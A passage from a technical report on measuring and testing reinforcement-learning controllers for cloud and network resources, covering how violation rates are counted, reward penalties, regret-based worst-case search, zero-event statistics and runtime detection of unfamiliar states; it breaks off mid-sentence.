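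The 2023 revision of the paper replaces the earlier results with new ones for the same comparison. The violation rates fell to 0.147% and 0.614%, and the number of programs with which PROMPT had no violations rose from 8 to 18. Tardiness, labelled as a geometric mean, is now 1.07 against 1.89, which gives a severity advantage of 12.7. This time arithmetic means would increase the advantage, to about 76, again because of GemsFDTD. Both controllers missed the target in 0.54% of intervals with that program, but PROMPT's tardiness was 1.04 and Twig+'s was 167. Without GemsFDTD, the arithmetic advantage is about 7.

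The rates in the revision are multiples of 0.27%, so each program apparently had about 370 decision intervals, and 0.54% is two of them. Whether PROMPT's violations are 7 times or 76 times less severe therefore depends on two three-second intervals. PROMPT did not do better on every program. On roms, the controllers violated the constraint equally often, but PROMPT's violations were larger. On leslie3d, PROMPT violated it in 1.08% of intervals and Twig+ never did.

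The advantage in frequency is more consistent. It is about fourfold in both versions, with roughly 12 missed intervals against 50 in the revision. Background programs also ran 6% faster on average under PROMPT, so the advantage did not come from starving them. The speed of background programs belongs in any comparison of violations, since a controller can meet almost any target by giving the main service the whole machine.

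Penney and colleagues repeated the test with a different main program, one that connects mobile users to an operator's 5G network. They found violations in 0.024% of PROMPT's actions and 0.70% of Twig+'s, with tardiness of 1.13 and 4.64 respectively. They describe this as 29 times fewer violations and 28 times lower severity. If these tests were as long as the others, PROMPT's violations occurred in only about two intervals in total, too few to support the 28-fold difference in severity.

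### Sorting violations by size

A table of violations by size avoids the averaging problem. The 2022 version includes one comparing its controller with CLITE, which learns nothing in advance and searches for a good allocation by trying candidates. Both controlled the gateway for four hours under recorded real traffic, alongside a job training an image classifier.

| Packets lost per second | CLITE: intervals | CLITE: average loss | PROMPT: intervals | PROMPT: average loss |
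|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 4,806 | 34 | 4,935 | 17 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 50 | 4,241 | 40 | 2,464 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 58 | 31,487 | 7 | 18,330 |
| 100,000–1 million | 54 | 439,351 | 0 | – |
| Over 1 million | 14 | 1,827,077 | 0 | – |

CLITE lost more than 1,000 packets per second in 176 intervals and PROMPT did so in 47, a ratio of 3.7. In the band just above 1,000, the two have nearly the same number of intervals. But multiplying intervals by average loss shows that CLITE lost about 166 times as many packets as PROMPT. About 96% of CLITE's loss occurred in its 68 worst intervals, which make up 1.4% of the run. In the worst 14, or about 42 seconds, it lost roughly a tenth or more of all traffic.

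The cause was CLITE's search, which has to try bad allocations to find a good one. Near a cliff, a bad allocation causes a severe violation. CLITE searches again whenever demand has changed enough, so the number of such episodes in a test depends on how much the traffic varies. The table makes this obvious, whereas a frequency of 3.5% would not have revealed it. The table's one weakness is its bottom band. Penney and colleagues used a threshold of 250 packets per second in their prediction tests, and if the target here was similar, the band mixes intervals that met it with intervals that missed it.

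### What counts as one violation

The frequency of violations also depends on the unit used to count them. Reyhan and Coleri (2025), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation with Peak Age of Information*, simulated sensors that report by radio to a central controller. A learned policy chose the length of each sensor's transmissions, and no sensor was allowed to transmit at more than 250 milliwatts. This rule limits a resource rather than service quality, but the counting problem is the same.

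Under a policy without any safety mechanism, at least one of 50 sensors exceeded the power limit in 83.9% of episodes, and the average share of sensors over the limit was 1.68%. With 20 sensors, the figures were 77.9% and 4.01%. Going from 50 sensors to 20 therefore reduced the share of episodes with a violation but more than doubled the average share of sensors over the limit.

An average of 1.68% of 50 sensors is 0.84 sensors in violation per episode, and 4.01% of 20 sensors is 0.80. At least one sensor was in violation in 83.9% of episodes in the 50-sensor network and 77.9% in the 20-sensor network, so nearly every episode with a violation must have had exactly one such sensor. The policy behaved in much the same way in both networks, and the percentage of sensors in violation differed mainly because the number of sensors did.

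Neither rate shows whether the same sensor broke the limit each time. If so, that sensor broke it most of the time, even though the average looked excellent. Reyhan and Coleri report that the learned policies often exceeded the limit for certain sensors to improve overall performance. An operator with many customers on one system should look at the violation rate of the worst-served customer as well as the average.

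When a controller has several limits, readers need to know which one a violation rate refers to, because reporting only one can make a controller that often breaks another look good. When Reyhan and Coleri required fresher data from the sensors, choosing transmission lengths at random broke the power limit in only 4.2% of episodes, compared with 87.1% for the learned policy. But the random choices broke a second limit, on fitting all transmissions into the schedule, in 96% of episodes, compared with 2.3% for the learned policy.

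On a server, the length of the measurement window has a similar effect. Suppose a server has a target for 99th-percentile latency and stalls for 0.2 seconds once a minute, making every request during the stall too slow. In a five-second window, the stall affects 4% of requests, more than the permitted 1%, so the window misses the target. One window in 12 then counts as a violation, a frequency of 8.3%. With 0.2-second windows, the frequency is one in 300, or 0.33%, provided that the stall falls within a single window. With one-minute windows, only 0.33% of requests in each window are slow, so there are no violations. Papers that use different windows therefore measure different things, even if both report "violation frequency".

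The percentage of time intervals with a violation does not measure how many requests were affected. If a controller misses its target in 1% of intervals, and traffic in those intervals is four times the average, then 4% of requests arrived during a violation. Overload causes many violations, so counting intervals will often understate the share of requests affected.

Contracts define these units in ways that can surprise an engineer. NetApp's *Performance SLO for Keystone*, the terms for a storage service, defines degraded performance as the minutes per incident in which 90th-percentile latency misses its target. NetApp samples latency every five minutes and uses the 90th percentile over 24 hours as the daily figure. A storage volume could therefore exceed the target by any margin in up to 28 of the day's 288 samples, or two hours and 20 minutes, and still meet the daily target.

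### Penalties in the reward

A controller learns from its reward, so the shape of the penalty determines which violations it tries hardest to avoid. Three penalties described earlier differ a great deal here: the flat one in the autoscaling tests of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, RAPID's clipped ratio, and PROMPT's logarithm, which is also clipped:

$$r = -\min\bigl(\log_{10}\rho,\ 3\bigr).$$

| Measured/target | Flat | Clipped ratio | Clipped logarithm |
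|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

A flat penalty marks the limit clearly and suits a contract that counts missed intervals. But once a miss is certain, the penalty for that interval is the same however severe the miss is. In the autoscaling tests, each running replica also lowers the score, so a controller facing an overload that no allocation could prevent would score higher in that interval by running fewer replicas. Only the prospect of later misses from the resulting backlog discourages this.

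The logarithmic penalty distinguishes violations by size up to a thousand times the target, which is useful for packet loss. Penney and colleagues clip it beyond that to keep learning stable. However, it barely penalizes a 5% overshoot. PROMPT keeps away from the limit mainly because it would lose the positive reward, between 0 and 1, when the predicted loss is over the target.

The two controllers from the earlier example show that a training reward can rank controllers differently from the measure used to judge them. Over 10,000 intervals, A has 1,000 small misses and B has five huge ones. The total penalties for A and B are 1,000 and 5 under the flat penalty, 1,050 and 12.5 under the clipped ratio, and 21 and 5 under the logarithm. A's penalty is about 4 to 200 times B's, although the weighted score rates the controllers equal and most operators would rather have A. Counting forfeited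 positive rewards would widen the gap, since A forfeits them 200 times as often. Anyone who plans to judge a controller by total overshoot or by its worst minute should first check that the training reward does not give better scores to controllers that do worse on that measure.

The penalty should also be smooth, because an erratic one is hard to learn from. In *QoS-Aware State-Augmented Learnable Framework for 5G NR-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence*, Fasihi and Mark simulated a controller that adjusts how long transmitters wait before using a radio channel shared by 5G and Wi-Fi. The average delay of high-priority traffic had to stay within 2 ms. They passed the relative violation through a hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1. They then averaged the result over time. With their setting, an overshoot of 5% becomes 0.10, one of 100% becomes 0.96, and anything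 larger is practically 1.

Without this treatment, delay often spiked above the limit and its 95th percentile stayed there. With it, the smoothed delay remained below the limit, with fewer and shorter violations. Fasihi and Mark changed the scaling and the averaging together, so the experiment does not show which one helped. The constraint also applies to the average delay, which was 0.52 ms in a later comparison, about a quarter of the limit, so meeting the constraint is weak evidence that spikes were controlled.

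All of these penalties have a fixed scale, and a fixed scale can be too small. In the example at the start of the report, the aggressive policy beat the cautious one by 0.3 over ten steps despite missing the target once. An additional penalty of more than 0.3 per miss would have reversed the order, but the designer has to know that in advance. The alternative is to let the penalty grow until violations stop paying. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, do this for medical supplies and pesticide. After each round of training they update a penalty factor $\kappa$ by

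$$\kappa \leftarrow \max(0,\ \kappa + \beta \cdot \text{violation}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The factor rises in proportion to the violation and falls when there is room to spare. Here, however, the violation is the amount by which an expected total exceeds its limit. For a latency target, the same approach with an average constraint would let good intervals pay for bad ones, unless the quantity summed is the overshoot with compliant intervals set to zero.

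A controller can also receive information about both whether a limit was violated and by how much. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) allocates processors to jobs that train machine-learning models, with goals for time, cost and utilization. The controller's state includes six yes/no flags for compliance and six severity scores between 0 and 1. When a goal is missed, its weight in the reward rises by half the severity, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. For example, a user who cares mostly about time starts with weights of 0.6 for time, 0.1 for cost and 0.3 for utilization. If the job exceeds its budget with a severity of 0.8, the weight on cost rises to 0.5 before rescaling and 0.36 after it. With a severity of 0.1, the rescaled weight would be only 0.14, whereas a yes/no flag alone would lead to the same weight in both cases.

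### Matching the measure to the harm

Where a contract sets financial penalties for violations, the operator should measure them exactly as the contract defines them, using the same window, percentile and exclusions. Penney and colleagues suggest that Twig+'s higher violation rate could cost a provider millions of dollars in penalties. That could be true under a contract with a charge for each missed interval, but the same violations might cost nothing under terms like NetApp's daily percentile.

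If the harm is wasted time, as when employees wait for a slow internal system, the natural measure is the integral of overshoot weighted by the number of requests. It gives the total extra waiting time, so delaying 200 people by one second counts the same as delaying one person by 200 seconds. For lost packets or failed requests, the total number lost or failed measures the harm more directly.

Some harm begins only at a threshold above the latency target. A calling program may time out after 100 ms and resend its request, which adds load to an already struggling service. How often latency exceeds 100 ms then matters more than how often it exceeds the 10 ms target. A convex weight is a rough substitute when the threshold is unknown. If users abandon a page after a few seconds, the harm levels off, so a capped measure is appropriate.

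For a voice call or a machine steered over a network, the length of a failure matters most. A call remains usable with many isolated gaps of a fifth of a second but not with ten seconds of silence, so the operator should set a limit on the longest incident. If even one violation is unacceptable, the operator should measure the share of days or runs with any violation instead of an average. Estimating that share takes many runs. After 100 days without a violation, a true rate of 3% of days is still plausible, since a controller with that rate would have no violations in 100 independent days about 5% of the time.

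## Testing a controller on conditions outside its training

Good results on the training workload are a poor guide to how a controller will behave under other conditions. An evaluator needs to test it under conditions not used in training, and needs a way to tell whether it fails because a condition is unfamiliar or because it is hard. The evaluator can either choose the test conditions in advance and measure the violation rate in each, or search for the conditions in which the controller does worst.

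### Setting up the test

The evaluator should withhold whole patterns from training, such as every sudden spike or every run with a certain background job, and test the controller on those. The common method of setting aside a random tenth of the recorded intervals makes the test too easy, because an interval at 14:05 closely resembles those at 14:00 and 14:10, which were in the training data. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a congestion controller on recordings of mobile networks and tested it on recordings of wired ones, then did the reverse. Both times it performed worse than BBR, a widely used hand-written algorithm. Another controller, trained on synthetic network links, compared well with BBR on new links from the same range but did much worse on real recordings.

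A withheld pattern may also be harder than the training pattern. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can train a second controller on the withheld pattern. Let $f_{A \to B}$ be the violation frequency on pattern B after training on pattern A. The part due to unfamiliarity is then

$$f_{A \to B} - f_{B \to B}.$$

If the two frequencies are 8% and 7%, unfamiliarity accounts for one percentage point, and the other seven would have occurred anyway. An easier check is to run a fixed rule on both patterns. The rule is not trained, so any rise in its violations comes from the difficulty of the pattern.

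The evaluator should tune the baseline rule as carefully as the learned controller. With the Kubernetes autoscaler, a lower target for processor use means more replicas and fewer violations. Running the autoscaler at several targets produces a curve of violations against cost, and a learned controller is an improvement only if its results fall below that curve.

Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, can produce very different policies. The evaluator should therefore train several policies with different seeds and publish the result of each, since an operator deploys a single policy rather than an average.

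Finally, testers should report results separately for each condition. If condition $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of an operator's traffic and the controller's violation frequency there is $f_k$, the overall frequency is $\sum_k w_k f_k$. The shares differ between operators, so each operator needs the individual $f_k$ to calculate its own overall frequency.

### Six algorithms trained on one workload

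RLScale-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' test of trained autoscalers on five new traffic patterns, follows much of this procedure. All six learning algorithms had the same network size, reward and number of training steps (50,000), with five seeds each. A run lasted 240 steps of 15 seconds, or one simulated hour. At each step the controller could add or remove up to two replicas, within a range of one to ten. A step was a violation if 95th-percentile latency exceeded 500 ms or more than 5% of requests failed.

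The table gives the average number of violations for the Kubernetes rule and four of the algorithms, with the standard deviation across seeds where it is not zero.

| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 1.9 ± 2.5 | 475.2 ± 433.8 | 791.9 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 452.1 ± 412.7 | 753.5 |
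| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 593.2 ± 541.5 | 988.6 |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 8.1 ± 7.5 | 75.0 ± 68.5 | 125.0 |
| Sudden spikes | 15.0 | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 18.9 ± 24.6 | 180.0 ± 164.3 | 300.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO generalizes to constant, periodic and rising traffic but fails to extrapolate to bursts and spikes, which it did not see in training. Their figures do not support the conclusion about bursts and spikes. PPO already had 12.6 violations on its training workload, and bursty traffic added only 1.1, far less than the variation between seeds. With the same change in traffic, the rule-based controller, which is not trained, went from 10.8 violations to 30.0. On spikes, violations rose by about half for PPO and by about 40% for the rule. Bursts and spikes are therefore harder even for a controller without training, and there is little sign that unfamiliarity added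 to PPO's difficulty. No agent was trained on bursts or spikes, so PPO cannot be compared directly with one that had seen them.

They also write that the rule trails the best learned agents on both patterns, but the averages support this only for bursts. On spikes, the rule's 15.0 is lower than the average of any learned algorithm, including the two that the table omits (23.3 for A2C and 32.5 for DQN). However, five seeds are too few to rank PPO and the rule on spikes, since a 95% confidence interval for PPO's average runs from 0 to about 41. On bursts, the interval runs from about 7 to 21, well below the rule's 30.

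PPO's advantage on bursts came at 24% higher cost. A rule with a target of about 56% instead of 70% would use roughly 24% more replicas, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many violations it would have. They chose 70% as a realistic production setting and did not tune it to these workloads. Their formula for the rule also omits the autoscaler's five-minute memory, which could keep extra replicas running from one burst to the next. But the rule could do worse on a real cluster than in the simulation. *SLO-Scaler* (2026), which describes an autoscaler that forecasts load, reports that threshold-based scaling lags by 30–90 seconds, or two to six steps of the benchmark.

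The units of the violation counts are also unclear. A run of 240 steps cannot contain 988.6 violations. The rule's five runs reportedly average 10.8 violations with no variation between them, which is impossible if each run has a whole number of violations. The counts must combine several runs or use some other unit. They can still be used to compare controllers if every controller's violations were counted the same way, but dividing 13.7 by 240 would not give a reliable violation frequency for PPO.

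TD3's results show why a controller should be trained and tested with several seeds. DDPG settled on a single replica with every seed. On each workload, TD3's average number of violations is 60% of DDPG's, and its standard deviation is, within rounding, what would result if three seeds matched DDPG and the other two had no violations. TD3's average cost fits this explanation if those two policies ran close to ten replicas all the time. The average of 75 violations on bursty traffic therefore describes none of the five policies. A researcher who used one seed would have seen either no violations or as many as DDPG had, and would have needed the replica count to discover that the policy without violations had only learned to run nearly all the available replicas.

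The benchmark does not record severity, so a step at 501 ms counts the same as one at ten seconds. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of nine simulated planning problems, such as scheduling power plants. It logs violations separately from the reward and scales some of them by size. An autoscaling benchmark could do the same. But the case studies in *SafeOR-Gym* are deterministic, so repeating an episode adds little information about unfamiliar conditions.

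### Searching for avoidable failures

Hand-picked test patterns cover only what the evaluator thought of. A search program can try many more, but if it looks only for low scores, it will tend to find outages in which no controller could do well. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that searches instead for large regret, the gap between what the controller achieves and what was achievable under the same conditions.

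A scenario $e = (u_0, \dots, u_{T-1})$ is a sequence of conditions, such as the bandwidth available at each step. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ in that scenario is

$$J(\pi; e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, e\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The regret is

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e),$$

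where $\Pi$ is a set of reference policies.

Suppose the controller scores 5 during an outage, when the best reference scores 7, and 30 after a brief drop in bandwidth, when the best reference scores 85. A search for low scores would return the outage, while a search for high regret would return the drop in bandwidth, where the regret is 55 instead of 2.

The operator restricts the search to feasible scenarios by listing constraints, such as packet loss below 0.01% or a maximum rate of capacity change. For an autoscaler, the constraints might be that demand never exceeds 300 requests per minute and never more than triples between steps. The search returns conditions that will never occur if the constraints are too loose, and may exclude the next real incident if they are too tight.

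Nobody can compute the best possible policy for every scenario, so Hè and colleagues use existing heuristics as references. They tested three learned controllers:

- Sage sets the rate at which a sender puts data on a network. Its reference is the best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three hand-written algorithms.
- Park assigns each incoming job to one of ten servers of different speeds. Its reference is the best of three simple rules, which choose the server that would finish the job soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one.
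- Pensieve chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video. Its reference tries every sequence of the six quality levels for the next $K$ pieces. There are $6^K$ of these, which is manageable for small $K$, whereas a whole video of 48 pieces has $6^{48}$.

The best of several heuristics, chosen separately for each scenario, makes a strong reference because one heuristic often does well where another fails. Pensieve's reference has the further advantage of using the actual bandwidth for upcoming video chunks, which no controller could know in advance. Part of Pensieve's regret therefore comes from not knowing future bandwidth.

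The search program is a reinforcement learner. At each step it observes the state of the system and sets the next bandwidth, loss or job arrival. The controller and the references run in separate copies of the system under identical conditions, and the gap between them is the search program's reward. Hè and colleagues let it change the network rather than the controller's inputs, because Sage's 69 inputs depend on one another and changing them directly could produce readings that no real network would generate, such as massive packet loss on a link with no congestion.

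### What the search guarantees

Let $\hat R(e)$ be the regret against the reference that the search actually uses, $\tilde e$ the scenario it returns and $e^\star$ the true worst case. Hè and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. At least one scenario is feasible, and a worst one exists.
2. All total rewards are finite.
3. The search comes within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible $\hat R$.
4. In each scenario, the reference comes within $\delta(e)$ of the best policy in $\Pi$.

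A weaker reference can only make the regret look smaller, so $\hat R(e) \le R(e)$, and by the fourth assumption the difference is at most $\delta(e)$. Therefore

$$R(\tilde e) \;\ge\; \hat R(\tilde e) \;\ge\; \hat R(e^\star) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; R(e^\star) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^\star).$$

Suppose the search finds a regret of 64 points, $\varepsilon$ is 5 and $\delta(e^\star)$ is 10. The worst feasible regret is then between 64 and 79.

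The lower end of that range follows from the test alone. A reference did 64 points better than the controller under feasible conditions, so the worst-case gap is at least 64 points. The upper end depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which are unknown in practice. Hè and colleagues say they do not claim that a reinforcement-learning search will always satisfy the third assumption, so a search that finds only small gaps does not rule out larger ones.

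"Best" also means best within $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains only three heuristics and the search runs all three, $\delta$ is zero, but the guarantee covers only failures that one of the three would have avoided. $J$ is an expected value, but a test measures individual runs, so the measured gaps are noisy. A search that keeps the largest of many such gaps will tend to overstate them, so it's worth rerunning each discovered scenario several times before relying on its measured gap.

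### What the search found

In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Sage performed 63.8% worse than its reference on average, compared with 1.7% worse on normal traffic. Park performed 43.5% worse, compared with 0.3%. The paper's abstract reports these two results as a range of 43–64%. Pensieve's gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, averaged 4.84, compared with 1.09 on normal traffic.

Random testing was the next-best method after REGUARD for Pensieve and Sage. For Sage, it found an average gap of 40.7%, nearly two-thirds as large as REGUARD's. For Park, the next-best method found a gap of only 7%. Random testing takes little effort, so an evaluator may as well start with it, but it can miss a lot, as the Park result shows.

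The scenarios also show how the controllers fail. In one, bandwidth falls from 150 to 5 megabits per second, and Sage cuts its congestion window, the amount of data it allows in transit, from 261 packets to 11. Sage then takes more than nine seconds to return to half the earlier value, whereas BBR takes 50 milliseconds. In Park's scenarios, short bursts of large jobs precede a stream of small ones. Park sends 76% of all jobs to one slow server, up from 6% under normal workloads. At least one fast server is idle at 98% of Park's decisions, so more hardware would not have helped.

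### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD then uses the discovered failures to protect the controller without retraining it. In each run where the regret exceeds a threshold, it compares the controller's actions with those of the reference that did better, and marks a state as risky if the reference outperforms the controller from that state. It labels a risky state "back off" if the controller was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. It uses the label "abstain" where the regret is small or the right direction is unclear.

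A rule-learning program condenses these labels into short conditions on the controller's own readings. The thresholds are percentiles of each reading under normal traffic. One of Sage's rules, in words, is:

If packet loss has just risen into its top 5%, the minimum recent loss is also in its top 5%, the round-trip time is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth, the controller should send data faster.

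A short round-trip time means packets are not waiting in a queue. Together with the low delivery rate, this suggests that Sage cut its sending rate too far in response to the loss.

When a rule applies, REGUARD moves Sage's action $a_t$ by a fixed step $\Delta$ and keeps it within the permitted range:

$$a_t^{\text{prot}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{abstain} \\ \text{clip}(a_t - \Delta) & \text{back off} \\ \text{clip}(a_t + \Delta) & \text{push harder} \end{cases}$$

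Park and Pensieve choose from a list of options, so the rules exclude some options and the controller picks the one it ranks highest among the rest. In states where no rule applies, the controller acts as it would without the rules. Checking the rules is quick, as Sage has 10 ms for each decision and uses about half of that with the rules, compared with 41% without them.

After learning a set of rules, REGUARD searches for failures again with those rules protecting the controller, then learns a new set from all the failures found so far. Repeating the search matters because one severe weakness can hide others. Sage's average gap in the worst cases found fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and to 3.8% after two, then barely changed after a third.

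On held-out scenarios of the kind REGUARD had found, the first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's gap, 80% of Sage's and 79% of Park's, although the values plotted in an earlier version of the paper give 73% for Park. The rules also slightly improved all three controllers on normal traffic. Their effect varied on scenarios from other search methods. They removed at least 90% of Sage's gap on two such sets. They removed 75% of Pensieve's gap on random scenarios, but only 22% on scenarios from Indago, a method that predicts which conditions will make a controller fail.

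The rules use only the controller's own readings, so they cannot respond to anything hidden from the controller. Their thresholds come from normal traffic at one time and would need updating when normal traffic changes. Like the regret, the rules also depend on the references, so if every heuristic fails in the same situation, the rules have no better action to copy.

### Why more training did not fix Sage

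The obvious alternative is to keep training the controller on the cases where it failed. Hè and colleagues tried this and measured how much avoidable performance loss remained, scaled for each scenario's difficulty.

| Version of Sage | REGUARD's scenarios | Normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned on REGUARD's scenarios | 0.201 | 0.078 |
| Fine-tuned on scenarios from all search methods | 0.141 | 0.136 |
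| Original with rules | 0.058 | 0.006 |

Fine-tuning on all the scenarios halved the gap in the bad cases but made the gap on normal traffic 15 times as large, so the resulting controller was about equally mediocre in both.

Hè and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks store what they learn. The same weights determine Sage's action in every state. Adjusting them to make Sage send more after packet loss therefore also changes its behaviour on healthy links, whereas a rule changes the action only where its conditions hold.

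Two features of the fine-tuning data probably made the damage worse. The data came only from difficult scenarios, so nothing in it rewarded Sage for preserving its normal behaviour. It also consisted of recordings of Sage's own runs, which would contain few examples of fast recovery to learn from. The result is good evidence against fine-tuning on failures alone, but weaker evidence against retraining on a mixture of normal and difficult traffic, or with fresh trial and error.

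### One baseline or several

Genet, the system that Xia and colleagues built, also looks for conditions in which a learned controller falls behind a rule. For a configuration $p$, which specifies such things as a bandwidth range and how often the bandwidth changes, it computes

$$\text{Gap}(p) = R(\pi^{\text{rule}}, p) - R(\pi^{\text{rl}}, p).$$

Here $R$ is the average reward, by default over ten random environments with that configuration. Genet looks for a large gap using Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next. In 15 trials, it found gaps almost as large as those found in 100 random trials.

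The two systems have different purposes. Genet uses the gap to choose what the controller should train on next. Xia and colleagues avoided measuring the gap to the optimum because some environments with a large gap are so erratic that more training hardly helps. In their example, training on such an environment barely improved the controller there and made it worse in another. It does not matter for a test whether more training would easily fix a failure.

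A single baseline also hides any weakness it shares with the controller. Cubic treats random packet loss as congestion and slows down unnecessarily. Xia and colleagues' controller therefore rarely fell behind Cubic as random loss increased, which made Genet unlikely to select lossy networks. The same would happen in RLScale-Bench if the Kubernetes rule were the only baseline. PPO had fewer violations than the rule on bursty traffic, so a search for gaps would miss bursts, even though SAC's results show that fewer violations were possible. Xia and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap to any of several baselines, which is in effect what REGUARD does.

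Neither system covers conditions outside the range it searches. In tests on real internet connections, Genet's congestion controller did worse than its baselines on one path. Xia and colleagues explain that the path had a deeper queue than any in training.

### Regret is not a missed target

REGUARD's results all measure lost performance. None of the three controllers had a latency or loss target to meet, so Sage's 64% gap is not a violation rate. A controller can have large regret and still meet its target, for example by using twice the replicas it needs. It can also miss the target with no regret, if every reference misses it by as much.

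To search for avoidable violations, an evaluator would replace the reward with a measure of violation. If $v_\pi(e)$ is the share of intervals in scenario $e$ in which policy $\pi$ misses the target, then

$$R_v(e) = v_\pi(e) - \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} v_{\pi'}(e).$$

Using the average overshoot for $v$ instead would direct the search towards severe violations.

Before starting the search, the operator has to decide how much a reference policy may spend, because a policy that gives the service every available resource will almost always have the fewest violations. Two of the TD3 policies in RLScale-Bench apparently did this and had no violations on any workload. Compared with them, all of PPO's 13.7 violations on bursty traffic were avoidable. If $\Pi$ contains only controllers that cost no more than PPO, the best of them on that traffic is DQN, with 17.4 violations, so PPO has no regret.

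### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a controller completes a test without a single violation. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley popularized in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

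A clean run of 240 steps, the length of a run in RLScale-Bench, gives an upper limit of 3/240, or 1.25%. A day has 5,760 steps of 15 seconds, so the controller could still be missing its target 72 times a day. Longer tests lower the limit:

| Violation frequency to rule out | Clean steps needed | Time at 15 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5.2 days |

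If one violation occurs, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/$n$, so a single violation in 3,000 steps still leaves a frequency of 0.16% plausible.

These times are optimistic, because consecutive steps are not independent. A traffic spike that overloads the service usually does so for several steps, and hours of quiet traffic don't test how the controller handles spikes. If spikes cause the violations, each spike is one trial. A 12.5-hour test with 20 spikes and no violations has only 20 relevant trials, and the controller could still fail on up to about 14% of spikes. Replaying 300 different spikes without a violation would reduce that to 1%, and would take much less time than waiting for them to occur. The spikes need to differ, because 300 replays of the same recording would be nearly identical trials.

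Using the upper limit as an estimate of the true rate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious limit may backfire when used in further calculations. Suppose controller A has run for 100 days without a violation and controller B for 1,000. Their upper limits are 3% and 0.3% of days, but the difference comes entirely from the length of the tests, so it is not evidence that B is safer.

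Combining limits makes the excess caution worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose each of ten services has had 100 clean days, which puts an upper limit of 3% on its daily chance of a violation. Adding these gives a 30% limit on the chance that at least one service has a violation on a given day. But if all ten were clean on the same 100 days, the whole system also had 100 clean days, so its limit is 3%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all available information, not just the test. For a controller, that could include the previous version's record, if the new version is similar enough.

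However many trials a controller completes without a violation, they don't show how it will behave in conditions the test left out. Three thousand violation-free trials in which traffic triples are no evidence about a spike in which it rises sixfold. A worst-case search selects scenarios because the controller fails in them, so the share of its scenarios with a violation does not estimate how often violations will happen in operation. To estimate that, the operator needs to know how common such conditions are, which only records of real traffic can show.

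## Detecting unfamiliar states during operation

No test covers every condition a controller will meet, so a deployed controller needs a monitor, a program that checks at each interval whether to trust the next decision. Because this check happens before the resulting latency or loss is known, it relies on indirect signs that the current state is unlike those the controller learned from.

A learned system can fail in different kinds of situations, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* with the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data has too few examples of it. The detector may also fail on a sign that the data covers well, because training went wrong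 for that sign. For an autoscaler designed for up to 300 requests per minute, the equivalents are a load of 900, a rare kind of spike below 300, and an ordinary load that the policy handles badly. Comparing readings with the training data can reveal the load of 900 and perhaps the rare spike, but not the ordinary load.

### Three signals

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) compared three signals that a monitor could use. They knew of no earlier comparison of such signals for sequential decisions.

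Novelty detection uses only the controller's inputs. Rotman and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a small region containing most of the training data. It outputs +1 for a new sample inside the boundary and −1 for one outside. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a newer method, which trains a neural network on familiar observations to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network has not learned to match those outputs on unfamiliar observations, so a large error indicates novelty.

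Policy disagreement needs several policies, trained in the same environment from different random starting weights. Training pushes them towards good decisions in familiar states, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. Let $\pi_i(s)$ be the probabilities that policy $i$ gives to the available actions in state $s$, and $\bar\pi(s)$ their average. The disagreement is

$$U_\pi(s) = \sum_i D\bigl(\pi_i(s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(s)\bigr),$$

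where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If three policies all give 90% to adding a replica and 10% to doing nothing, $U_\pi$ is 0. If one of them reverses those figures, it rises to about 1.

Value disagreement involves a single policy. Several networks, again with different starting weights, each estimate the total future reward $V_i(s)$ that this policy will collect from the current state, and

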